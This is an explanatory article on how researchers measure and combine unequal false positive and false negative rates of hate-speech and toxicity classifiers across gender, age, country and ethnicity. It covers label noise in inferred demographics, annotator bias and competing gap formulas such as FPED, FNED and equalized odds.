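# Measuring unequal errors across gender, age, country and ethnicity in hate-speech and toxicity classifiers, and combining them into one unfairness score

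## How can a toxicity classifier treat groups unequally?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to strike readers as abusive. A hate-speech classifier does the same for a narrower kind of abuse. News sites, forums and social media platforms use both to decide which posts to hide, delay or pass to a human moderator, and researchers use them to study online abuse. The classifiers can make more mistakes on text by or about some groups of people than others. Researchers have measured these differences by gender, age, country and ethnicity, among other things, and often combine the results into a single unfairness score to rank classifiers.

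### From a score to a decision

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists scores for insults, threats and identity attacks, among others.

To act on the score, somebody must pick a threshold, the value above which a comment counts as toxic. An older version of the commenting system Coral had a default of 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documentation. If a comment scored above 0.8, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the second version still scored too high, it went to a moderator instead of being published. Other sites delete the comment without sending it to a moderator, or leave it up but stop recommending it.

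*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the comment is toxic, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against an artificial dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. Researchers have nonetheless turned scores into yes-or-no labels at ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which one they used. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abusive ones.

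Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. But Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, so published results will depend on its scores for years. Its successors also still produce a yes-or-no decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems on large platforms in which small, fast models screen everything and large language models handle the harder cases, such as sarcasm. Anyone with a set of correctly labelled texts can count the mistakes of such a system in the same way as Perspective's.

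### Toxic and hateful

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Most later papers use this definition or a very similar one.

International law has no universal definition of hate speech, but the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page gives a working one: communication that attacks or disparages a person or group "on the basis of who they are", for instance their religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. Calling a stranger an idiot over a parking space is toxic, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't target the stranger's identity. A program that has mostly learned to spot rude words may give a low score to politely worded hate speech, such as a claim that some ethnic group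 is born stupid.

Many authors define hate speech as one kind of toxic speech, which is reasonable, but a toxicity score does not necessarily measure hate speech well. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review criticises studies that assume it does. Errors are calculated the same way for toxicity and hate-speech classifiers.

### Counting the errors

An attribute is a characteristic that divides people, such as gender, and a group is one value of that attribute, such as women. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, took tweets in five languages that earlier researchers had labelled for hate speech and added estimates of each user's gender, age, country and ethnicity. They split each attribute into two groups: women and men; people up to the median age and people above it; users inside and outside the main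 country for each language; and white and non-white users.

In the following invented example, one such attribute has groups A and B, and the test data contain 1,000 texts from each. Human annotators have marked every text as hateful or harmless.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, passed | 720 | 480 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 80 | 120 |
| Hateful, flagged (true positives) | 120 | 360 |
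| Hateful, missed (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
| **Base rate** (hateful texts ÷ all texts) | 20% | 40% |
| **False positive rate, FPR** (harmless flagged ÷ all harmless) | 10% | 20% |
| **False negative rate, FNR** (hateful missed ÷ all hateful) | 40% | 10% |
| **True positive rate, TPR** (1 − FNR) | 60% | 90% |
| **Accuracy** (correct decisions ÷ all texts) | 84% | 84% |

The classifier is twice as likely to flag a harmless text from group B as one from group A, and four times as likely to miss a hateful text from group A as one from group B. Yet its accuracy is the same for both groups, with 160 mistakes on each. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so more mistakes of one kind can be offset by fewer of the other.

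Experiments from 2019 found this pattern in classifiers trained on two widely used Twitter datasets, as reported in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022). The classifiers had a higher FPR on tweets whose wording suggested a Black author and a higher FNR on tweets whose wording suggested a white author.

FPR is a share of the harmless texts, not of the flagged ones, so an FPR that looks modest in a test can mean that most of the flagged posts on a live platform are harmless. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that harmful content makes up at most 3% of tweets. At 3%, 1,000 tweets would include 30 hateful ones. A classifier with group A's FPR of 10% and group B's TPR of 90% would flag 27 of those 30, along with 97 of the 970 harmless tweets.

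Base rates in test data mostly reflect how people collected the data. Because hateful posts are rare, dataset builders search for them with keywords, which raises their share. In the corpus of Huang and colleagues, the base rate is 37% for English and 8.9% for Polish, but we can infer little about English and Polish speakers from this gap. Base rates also differ between groups within one dataset. Of the 1.8 million online comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people.

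Another measure, AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. A classifier can have a high AUC and still make poor decisions. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements in which the hate is mostly implicit, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75% of the hateful statements while flagging only 1% of the harmless ones, most likely because the threshold was much too high for that kind of text.

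### Where the difference comes from

A classifier can learn to treat a group's texts worse from its labelled training examples, without anyone writing a rule about the group. Borkan and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to learn the simplest association that predicts the labels. People often attack gay people and Muslims online, so the words "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many of the abusive training examples, and the classifier learns to give texts containing those words higher toxicity scores. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" was rated as toxic.

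Dialect and language can have the same effect, in either direction. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 on Perspective and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The threshold then turns a difference in scores into a difference in errors. Suppose harmless comments that mention gay people score somewhat higher than other harmless comments. With the same threshold for every group, more of them are wrongly flagged as toxic, which raises that group's FPR. If a group's hateful texts score low, as with the Hindi insult, more of them are missed, which raises its FNR.

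The effect can be large. In the 2025 audit, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people in the ToxiGen sample. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so the service must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

### Who gets hurt

A false positive silences someone who did nothing wrong. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) compare this to censorship in *Your fairness may vary*, and consider it especially troubling when it reduces the voices of minorities. A false negative leaves abuse online, where its target and others can read it.

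So the two errors usually harm different people. If A and B in the table are groups of authors, the false positives in column B harm members of group B. The 80 hateful texts missed in column A harm the people they attack and, if anything, benefit their authors. If A and B are instead the groups that the texts mention, the missed texts leave group A exposed to hate. A high FNR can therefore mean that the classifier is lenient towards a group or that it fails to protect it, depending on how the researchers assigned texts to groups.

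How bad each error is also depends on what the site does next. A false positive under Coral's old settings led to a warning and perhaps a wait for the commenter, which is much milder than deletion. There is no agreed way to weigh the two errors against each other, and commercial services balance them very differently. On a set of 50,000 online comments in the 2025 audit, Google's service flagged 58% of the harmless comments and missed 2% of the toxic ones, while Perspective flagged 3% and missed 21%. A children's forum might conceivably prefer Google's balance, but it would be a poor choice for a newspaper that wants debate under its articles.

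### What equal treatment could mean

Everything so far compares averages across groups, and requiring those averages to match is called group fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets out individual fairness as the principle that similar individuals should get similar treatment. The formal version requires a measure of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and the classifier's treatment of them may differ by no more than that. Baldini and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where group fairness requires comparable acceptance rates across ethnicities, while individual fairness requires the same decision for two applicants with similar credentials and different ethnicities.

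Group fairness and individual fairness don't guarantee each other. A classifier could have an FPR of 10% for both women and men and still flag nearly every harmless post by women who write in one dialect. Individual fairness would rule that out, but it requires a measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. An uncontroversial measure seems hard to find for short texts full of irony and slang. Group averages need only labels and counting, which probably explains much of their popularity.

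Two versions of group fairness matter most here. Demographic parity holds when the classifier flags the same share of texts from each group, whatever the texts contain. In the table, it flags 20% of group A's texts and 48% of group B's, so parity fails. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which holds when the groups have the same FPR and the same TPR. This means that among hateful texts, the chance of being flagged is the same for every group, and likewise among non-hateful texts. Equalized odds also fails in the table.

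Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is the wrong target, for two reasons that also apply to hate speech. If each group has 1,000 texts, with 200 hateful ones in group A and 400 in group B, a perfect classifier would flag 20% of group A's texts and 40% of group B's, which violates parity. A classifier that flagged the 200 hateful texts in group A and 200 harmless ones in group B would satisfy parity. Under equalized odds, the first classifier passes and the second fails.

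Comparing error rates assumes that the annotators' labels are correct, though. If annotators marked harmless posts from group B as hateful, a classifier that copies their mistake counts as correct. This is a real concern. Garg and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators were more likely to call a tweet non-toxic when they had been told the author's likely dialect or race. Demographic parity doesn't need these labels, which is probably its main advantage as a test of moderation.

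Papers sometimes confuse demographic parity with equalized odds. Huang and colleagues describe group fairness as every group having an equal probability of a positive prediction, which is demographic parity, but they measure differences in error rates, which relate to equalized odds. Later researchers adopted these measurements.

To turn error rates into a ranking of classifiers, researchers first calculate a rate for each group, such as the FPRs of 10% and 20% in the table. They then reduce the rates within each attribute to a gap, which here is 10 percentage points if they subtract one rate from the other. Doing this for gender, age, country and ethnicity gives four gaps per classifier, which they combine into one score, often by averaging. These steps require a group label on every text, which tweets do not come with.

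## Whose gender, age, country or ethnicity is measured, and how reliable are the labels?

A researcher who wants to group tweets by gender must first decide whether to record the gender of the author, the people the tweet mentions, or the annotator who judged it. The same goes for age, country and ethnicity. Suppose a white 25-year-old man in Brazil tweets, in English, "Women over 60 shouldn't be allowed to drive," and a Black 38-year-old woman in the United States labels the tweet as hateful. The age recorded for the tweet could be 25, over 60 or 38.

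| Grouping | Gender | Age | Country | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By author | man | 25 | Brazil | white |
| By people mentioned | women | over 60 | none | none |
| By annotator | woman | 38 | United States | Black |

If a classifier misses this tweet, an author-based test counts the miss in the FNRs for men, younger users, users outside the US and white users. A mention-based test counts it in the FNR for texts about women. Neither test uses the annotator's own attributes, but both depend on her judgement. Another annotator might have labelled the tweet harmless, in which case the classifier would have been correct to pass it.

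A dataset's demographic labels may describe its annotators or the people who wrote the posts, and the two are easy to confuse. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists hate-speech and toxicity datasets that record their annotators' gender, age, ethnicity or country. Such data can show whether men and women judge posts differently, but not whether a classifier makes more mistakes on posts by women.

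### How Huang and colleagues labelled the authors

To label tweet authors by demographic group, Huang and colleagues requested 16 published Twitter hate-speech datasets and obtained seven, in five languages. They reduced each dataset's labels to hate speech or not, and fetched the tweets and their authors' public profiles from Twitter.

| Language | Tweets | Users | Median age | Users in main country | Women | White |
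|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83,077 | 64,067 | 29 | 60% (US) | 50% | 51% |
| Italian | 5,671 | 3,810 | 43 | 78% (Italy) | 31% | 98% |
| Polish | 10,919 | 86 | 38 | 80% (Poland) | 32% | 90% |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | 600 | 26 | 44% (Brazil) | 57% | 51% |
| Spanish | 4,831 | 4,600 | 27 | 34% (Spain) | 46% | 55% |

Huang and colleagues inferred age, gender and ethnicity from users' profile photos with Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and sorted its ethnicity estimates into Asian, Black, Latino and white. They kept only users who looked at least 13, and used the first result if a photo showed several faces. Face++ can't estimate these attributes from a photo without a face, so the corpus presumably leaves out many anonymous accounts. They determined country by looking up the coordinates or well-formatted place name in a user's profile with Google Maps.

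The corpus's main strength is that its creators, unlike earlier researchers, deliberately did not infer these attributes from the tweets themselves. A hate-speech classifier judges a tweet by its words, so if the same words also determine the author's group, a difference between groups may just reflect how the researchers formed the groups.

Huang and colleagues then reduced each attribute to two groups because two groups are easier to balance, Face++ makes fewer errors on coarse categories, and experiments across five languages become simpler. But the groups don't mean the same thing in every language. The age cut-off is each language's median, so a 35-year-old is in the older group in English and in the younger group in Italian and Polish. The "main" country is home to only a third of the Spanish-language users. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse categories hide particular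 ethnic minorities and people with non-binary gender.

An author-based group can also contain very few people. The Polish tweets come from just 86 accounts. Part of the English data comes from a 2016 dataset in which two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and another wrote 99% of the racist ones, according to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021). For tweets like these, the "FNR for men" may reflect how one man writes more than how men write in general.

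### How accurate are the author labels?

To check Face++, Huang and colleagues picked 50 users at random in each language and had three crowd workers judge each photo. Face++ agreed with the majority for 82.8% of users on age group, 88.4% on ethnicity and 94.4% on gender. Within individual languages, agreement ranged from 76% for age in Spanish to 98% for gender in Italian and Polish. With 50 users per language, each single-language figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

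The workers saw the same photo as the software, so the check shows only whether people and Face++ agree on how somebody looks, not how old the users are or how they identify. The workers agreed with one another 98% of the time on gender, but only 80% of the time on age and ethnicity. Huang and colleagues say that these judgements are not ground truth.

The figure for ethnicity also overstates how accurate Face++ is. Face++ scored 96% in both Italian and Polish, but nearly all the Italian-language users and 90% of the Polish-language users count as white, so a program that always answered "white" would do almost as well. In the other three languages, the average is only 83%, about the same as for age.

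The check did not cover country. As the nearest substitute, *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used Google's service to find countries for the profile locations of people whose tweets appear in English, Arabic and Spanish hate-speech datasets. The service found a country for about two thirds of the locations. In a hand check of 50 matches per language, 92–96% were correct. But the hand check only tested whether the country matched the location in the profile. The user may have moved away, or never lived there, so the country labels are probably less accurate than 92–96%.

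Even a correct country label can be too coarse. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", which is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain. In Huang and colleagues' English data, Pakistani and British users are in the same "non-US" group.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Wrong group labels make a gap look smaller than it is, and simple algebra shows by how much. Let r₁ and r₂ be a classifier's true error rates for two groups, such as its FPRs for younger and older users. Let p₁ be the share of the texts labelled "younger" whose authors really are younger, and p₂ the share of those labelled "older" whose authors really are older. Each labelled group is a mixture of the two true groups:

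- observed rate for "younger" = p₁ × r₁ + (1 − p₁) × r₂
- observed rate for "older" = p₂ × r₂ + (1 − p₂) × r₁

Subtracting one line from the other gives:

**observed gap = true gap × (p₁ + p₂ − 1)**

With perfect labels, the factor in brackets is 1. If someone labelled the members of two equal-sized groups by tossing a coin, p₁ and p₂ would both be 0.5 and the measured gap would be zero, however unfair the classifier was.

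If two groups have true FPRs of 10% and 20%, and 82.8% of the demographic labels in each group are right, the observed FPRs are 11.7% and 18.3%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.6. The table repeats this calculation for all the attributes, using Face++'s accuracies as rough stand-ins for p₁ and p₂.

| Attribute | Accuracy in the check | Factor | A true gap of 10 points appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
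| Age | 82.8% | 0.66 | 6.6 points |
| Ethnicity | 88.4% | 0.77 | 7.7 points |
| Gender | 94.4% | 0.89 | 8.9 points |
| Country | not checked | unknown | unknown |

An unweighted average of the observed gaps therefore gives the true gaps unequal weights that nobody chose. Gender counts about a third more than age. A classifier with only a true 13-point age gap would get a better score than one with only a true 10-point gender gap, because the observed gaps would be 8.5 and 8.9 points. If we use the 83% accuracy for ethnicity from the three balanced languages, the ethnicity factor drops to 0.67 and ethnicity counts as little as age.

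These factors are rough, because the derivation rests on assumptions that hold better for some attributes than for others.

The formula needs the share of correct labels within each labelled group, but the check gives only overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is enough when the two labelled groups are the same size, because p₁ + p₂ is then twice the accuracy. The groups are roughly equal in size for age in every language, and for gender and ethnicity in English. They are very unequal for ethnicity in Italian, where fewer than 2% of users are labelled "non-white", so accuracy could be 96% even if every one of those labels were wrong.

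*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) proves that the mixing also depends on how common each true label is in each group. The shares p₁ and p₂ must therefore be calculated from the harmless texts for an FPR gap and from the hateful texts for an FNR gap. This correction is usually small. For example, with base rates of 20% and 40% and labels that are 82.8% accurate in both groups, the factor is 0.65 for the FPR gap and 0.61 for the FNR gap.

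Finally, the formula assumes that the classifier has the same error rates for mislabelled users as for the rest of their true group. This is doubtful for age. Face++ is much more likely to put a 30-year-old in the wrong group than a 60-year-old, and a 30-year-old probably writes much like a 28-year-old. Putting each in the other's group changes the measured error rates very little, so the true factor for age is probably higher than 0.66.

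Huang and colleagues defend inferred labels by arguing that a significant difference between the groups shows bias along some grouping, even if the groups don't match their names perfectly. This is a fair defence of the gaps they find because, under the assumptions above, wrong labels can shrink a gap but not create one. Apart from chance, an observed gap is therefore more likely to be too small than too large. The defence doesn't apply to small gaps, which could come from a fair classifier or from poor labels, and it doesn't justify comparing the age gap with the gender gap.

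### Labelling the people a text mentions

Mention-based labels don't require guessing who the author is, because the evidence is in the text. For the Civil Comments dataset, Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" The workers could pick more than one answer from a list, and they labelled 450,000 of the 1.8 million comments. Human readers can recognise that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people, which a search for the word "gay" would miss.

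The lists cover gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. They don't cover age or country, so nobody can calculate an average across gender, age, country and ethnicity from these labels. The groups also overlap. A comment about a husband and wife belongs to both the male and the female group, whereas Huang and colleagues put each author in exactly one group per attribute. The comments are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of them so that the workers would see mentions of identity often enough.

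A "gender gap" on Civil Comments therefore measures something different from one on Huang and colleagues' corpus. A classifier could wrongly flag many comments about women and still wrongly flag posts by women and men at the same rate.

### Dialect as a stand-in for ethnicity

Twitter profiles rarely state the user's ethnicity, so many researchers infer it from dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used a model that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on about 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The model estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not exclusive to them. Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as African American English if the probability was above 80%. *How AI Fails* (2025) uses the same probabilities and cut-off to select 10,000 tweets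 in each dialect. Halevy and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 60% because too few tweets passed at 80%.

Dialect is a weak guide to a person's ethnicity. In tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their ethnicity in a survey, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the model's dialect estimate and being African American.

Sap and colleagues found a larger gap when they grouped tweets by dialect than when they grouped them by self-reported ethnicity. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets and applied it to two other collections. By dialect, the average probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English, a ratio of about 2.1. By self-reported ethnicity, it was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of about 1.5. If dialect were simply a noisy label for ethnicity, the formula above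 would predict a smaller gap by dialect. The collections differ, so the comparison is loose, but a larger gap by dialect makes sense because the classifier reacts to wording and dialect sorts tweets by wording.

Grouping users by photo and by dialect can give opposite results. In Huang and colleagues' English data, the n-word and "bitches" were more typical of white users than of non-white users, while an earlier dialect-based study had associated such words with Black users. Huang and colleagues see this as a reason not to use the text to group users. They may be right, but their non-white group also includes Asian and Latino users, so the two studies did not compare the same groups.

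Grouping text by dialect is a good way to test whether a classifier penalises a way of writing. Because many Black users seldom tweet in the dialect, it gives a poor estimate of how much worse the classifier treats Black users in general.

### When the toxicity labels are biased

Even with perfect group labels, error rates depend on annotators' decisions about which texts are toxic. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used Twitter datasets and found that tweets more likely to be in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in one (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). Halevy and colleagues found that annotators of the first dataset had marked 98% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 80% of the rest.

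These figures alone don't prove that the annotators were biased. The builders of that dataset searched for tweets containing words from a hate-speech lexicon, which may have pulled in unusually rude tweets in one dialect. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Sap and colleagues told some annotators the likely dialect or race of the author, provides better evidence. Without that information, 42.5% of annotators said a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions also encouraged them to think about the author's race. The tweets were the same, so the label depends partly on what the annotator knows or assumes about the author. The experiment doesn't show which answer is right. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have softened their answers to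 avoid seeming prejudiced.

Biased labels can hide much of the gap between groups. In the invented example from the first section, group B had 600 harmless texts, of which the classifier flagged 120, an FPR of 20%. Suppose that 100 of the 400 group B texts labeled hateful were really harmless, and that the classifier flagged all 100 because it was trained on labels from similar annotators. Its true FPR for group B would be 220 out of 700, or 31%. If the labels for group A were correct, the true gap would be 21 percentage points instead of the measured 10.

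This problem may also affect the fairness tests on Huang and colleagues' corpus, because part of its English data comes from one of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues examined. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Halevy and colleagues had a related problem in one test set, where so few tweets in African American English counted as harmless that the FPR for that group was based on about a dozen tweets. They therefore also tested for demographic parity between the dialects.

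Replacing human annotators with large language models doesn't remove the bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages, each with the same content in standard American English and in African American English, and had 19 models label them as toxic or not. Eighteen models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Twenty invented messages are a small sample, but the result was consistent across models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. If a language model labels the test data and a similar model moderates content, the two may well make the same mistakes.

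### Whose judgement do classifiers match?

Annotators disagree about much more than dialect. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied whose judgement datasets and classifiers reflect. They collected 5,005 ratings from 484 online volunteers around the world on 300 texts from Dynahate, an English hate-speech dataset. For each demographic group, they averaged the ratings of each text and calculated how closely these averages correlated with Dynahate's labels and with the output of several classifiers, including Perspective.

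| Participants | Ratings | Correlation with Dynahate labels | Correlation with Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,798 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Women | 2,357 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Aged 20–30 | 2,114 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Aged 30–40 | 419 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Aged 40–50 | 256 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Grew up in English-speaking countries | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Grew up in African-Islamic countries | 234 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
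| White | 1,831 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Black | 287 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models match Western, white, college-educated and younger people best. Consistent with this, Dynahate's own annotators were mostly young, white, British native speakers of English.

But the differences in the table partly reflect group size. People from English-speaking countries gave about 13 ratings per text, and people from African-Islamic countries gave fewer than one. An average of 13 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it will correlate better with almost anything. The groups with few ratings do tend to have low correlations, and men and women, who gave similar numbers of ratings, have nearly identical correlations. For Perspective, white participants had the lowest correlation of any ethnic group. The study provides reasonable evidence that country matters,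 though probably less than the gap between 0.70 and 0.39 suggests. Its evidence on ethnicity is mixed, and there is no steady trend with age.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unequal numbers by collecting six ratings for each post about one of eight groups, three from members of that group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Any two panels of three people would disagree on some posts, but here outsiders tended to see more toxicity than members did in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and less in posts about Asian people. So a dataset with only outside annotators can overstate the toxicity of texts about one group and understate it for another, which distorts any comparison of error rates between them.

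Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' verdict as correct, and by that standard existing moderation tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average. Relying on members is defensible for posts that target their group, but members also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which deals with reclaimed slurs, criticises the division into members and outsiders for treating a community as if it had one opinion.

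Labels also vary with the annotator's age. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed 135,556 labels by 8,472 annotators, comparing every combination of an annotator attribute with a target attribute. In 900 of the 1,950 combinations, annotators with the attribute differed from other annotators by a statistically significant amount. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than others in the same posts, and middle-aged and older annotators saw more. Some earlier studies found younger annotators stricter, so the direction of the age effect isn't settled.

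Giorgi and colleagues also had a language model play each annotator, with the same age, gender and other attributes. In the model's labels, only 65 combinations showed a significant difference. Where the humans' labels showed one too, its strength and direction were essentially uncorrelated between the humans and the model. Stronger models might do better than the fairly small open ones they used, but such role-play can't yet be assumed to make up for missing annotators.

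Annotators' views of a group can also affect their labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, had 857 American adults rate eight social groups on traits such as intelligence and then label 56 posts about them. For each point lower that participants rated a group's intelligence on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3% fewer of the posts about it as hateful, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants rose by 25%. The effect on the number of hate labels is small, but the effect on disagreement means that mention-based error rates may rest on less reliable labels for some groups than for others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to call anti-Black language toxic less often than other annotators did,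 and African American English more often.

Researchers often can't check for any of this in their data. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were. Only 33 report the annotators' age, and 33 their gender.

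## How is the gap within one attribute calculated?

Researchers use several formulas to reduce the groups' false positive and false negative rates to one gap per attribute, and these formulas can rank the same classifiers differently.

### Equality differences

Huang and colleagues take their formulas from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). Dixon's group was working at Jigsaw on a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia's discussion pages. To measure how identity terms affected the classifier's mistakes, they wrote toxic and harmless sentence templates and filled them with 51 terms, including "gay", "lesbian" and "Canadian", which produced 77,000 test sentences. One harmless template has a blank before "person, ask me anything". Every term appears in the same templates, so if the classifier makes more mistakes on one term than on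 another, the term must be the cause.

For each term, Dixon and colleagues measured how far its FPR was from the FPR on the whole test set. They then added up the distances, and did the same for the FNR:

**FPED = Σ |FPR of the group − overall FPR|**

**FNED = Σ |FNR of the group − overall FNR|**

The Σ means a sum over all groups, and the vertical bars make negative differences positive. The names stand for false positive equality difference and false negative equality difference. Both are zero when all groups have the same error rates, a condition called equalized odds.

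Huang and colleagues kept the formulas but replaced the identity terms with groups of authors, so their sum for gender has only two parts, one for women and one for men. They also add the two results together:

**SUM-ED = FPED + FNED**

SUM-ED gives a 10-point difference in wrongly flagged posts the same weight as a 10-point difference in missed hate speech. It also doesn't show which group has the higher error rate, so a classifier that flags 20% of women's harmless posts and 10% of men's has the same FPED as one that does the reverse.

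### Seven gaps from one table

In the invented example from the first section, the classifier had an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% for group A, and an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% for group B. Across both groups, it wrongly flagged 200 of the 1,400 harmless texts and missed 120 of the 600 hateful ones, so its overall FPR was 14.3% and its overall FNR was 20%.

| Gap | Calculation | Result in percentage points |
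|---|---|---|
| FPED | 4.3 + 5.7 | 10 |
| FNED | 20 + 10 | 30 |
| SUM-ED | 10 + 30 | 40 |
| TPR gap | 90 − 60 | 30 |
| Equalized odds gap, maximum version | larger of 10 and 30 | 30 |
| Equalized odds gap, average version | (10 + 30) ÷ 2 | 20 |
| Demographic parity gap | 48 − 20 | 28 |

Papers usually report these gaps as fractions, such as 0.10 for 10 percentage points. The gaps all depend on the classification threshold, so Borkan and colleagues designed measures that compare the classifier's scores directly.

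The equalized odds gap combines the difference in FPR with the difference in TPR. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, uses the larger of the two, while some papers use the average. If a paper reports an "equalized odds difference" without saying which, the value here could be either 30 or 20.

The TPR gap is also called, confusingly, the difference in equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity as equal TPRs, but they had in mind decisions where the positive outcome is the one people want, such as getting a loan. In moderation, a positive is a flag, which nobody wants on their own post. For people who write harmless posts, equal opportunity should therefore mean equal FPRs. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) uses the term this way for a classifier that removes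 toxic comments, and *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) also compares FPRs under this name. People attacked by hate speech want it removed, so for them the TPR gap is the right measure. The "equal opportunity gap" in the table is therefore either 30 points or 10, depending on which definition the reader uses.

### With two groups, FPED is a plain difference

In the table, the FPED is 10 points, which is also what we get by subtracting one FPR from the other. This always happens with two groups. Let w be the share of the harmless texts that come from group 1. The overall FPR is then a weighted average of the two groups' rates:

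overall FPR = w × FPR₁ + (1 − w) × FPR₂

Subtracting this from each group's rate gives the two distances:

- distance for group 1 = (1 − w) × |FPR₁ − FPR₂|
- distance for group 2 = w × |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

Because the weights add up to 1, the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, and its distances from them add up to the distance between them. So **FPED = |FPR₁ − FPR₂|**, whatever the sizes of the groups. The same proof works for FNED, with hateful texts instead of harmless ones. SUM-ED with two groups is therefore always twice the average version of the equalized odds gap, so both rank classifiers in the same order.

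The maximum version can give a different order. Huang and colleagues report these age gaps for three classifiers on their English tweets:

| Classifier | FPED | FNED | SUM-ED | Larger of FPED and FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.163 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.135 | 0.083 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.118 | 0.041 | 0.159 | 0.118 |

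The recurrent network is slightly fairer than logistic regression under SUM-ED, the least fair of the three models under the maximum version, and the fairest under FNED alone. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but a researcher who wanted to recommend the recurrent network could find a standard formula that favours it.

### Authors without a label

The proof assumes that every text counted in the overall rate belongs to one of the two groups, which may not be true. For example, a Twitter user with no usable location in their profile has no country label, but a researcher might still include their tweets when calculating the overall FPR.

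If the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates, FPED still equals the plain difference between them. If it lies outside them, FPED equals the plain difference plus twice the distance from the overall rate to the nearer group's rate. If, in the example, authors without a label wrote another 1,400 harmless texts and the classifier flagged 40% of them, the overall FPR would rise to 27.1% and FPED would rise from 10 points to 24.3. With the same extra texts, if groups A and B both had an FPR of 10%, the overall rate would be 25% and FPED would be 30 points, even though the classifier treated the two groups identically.

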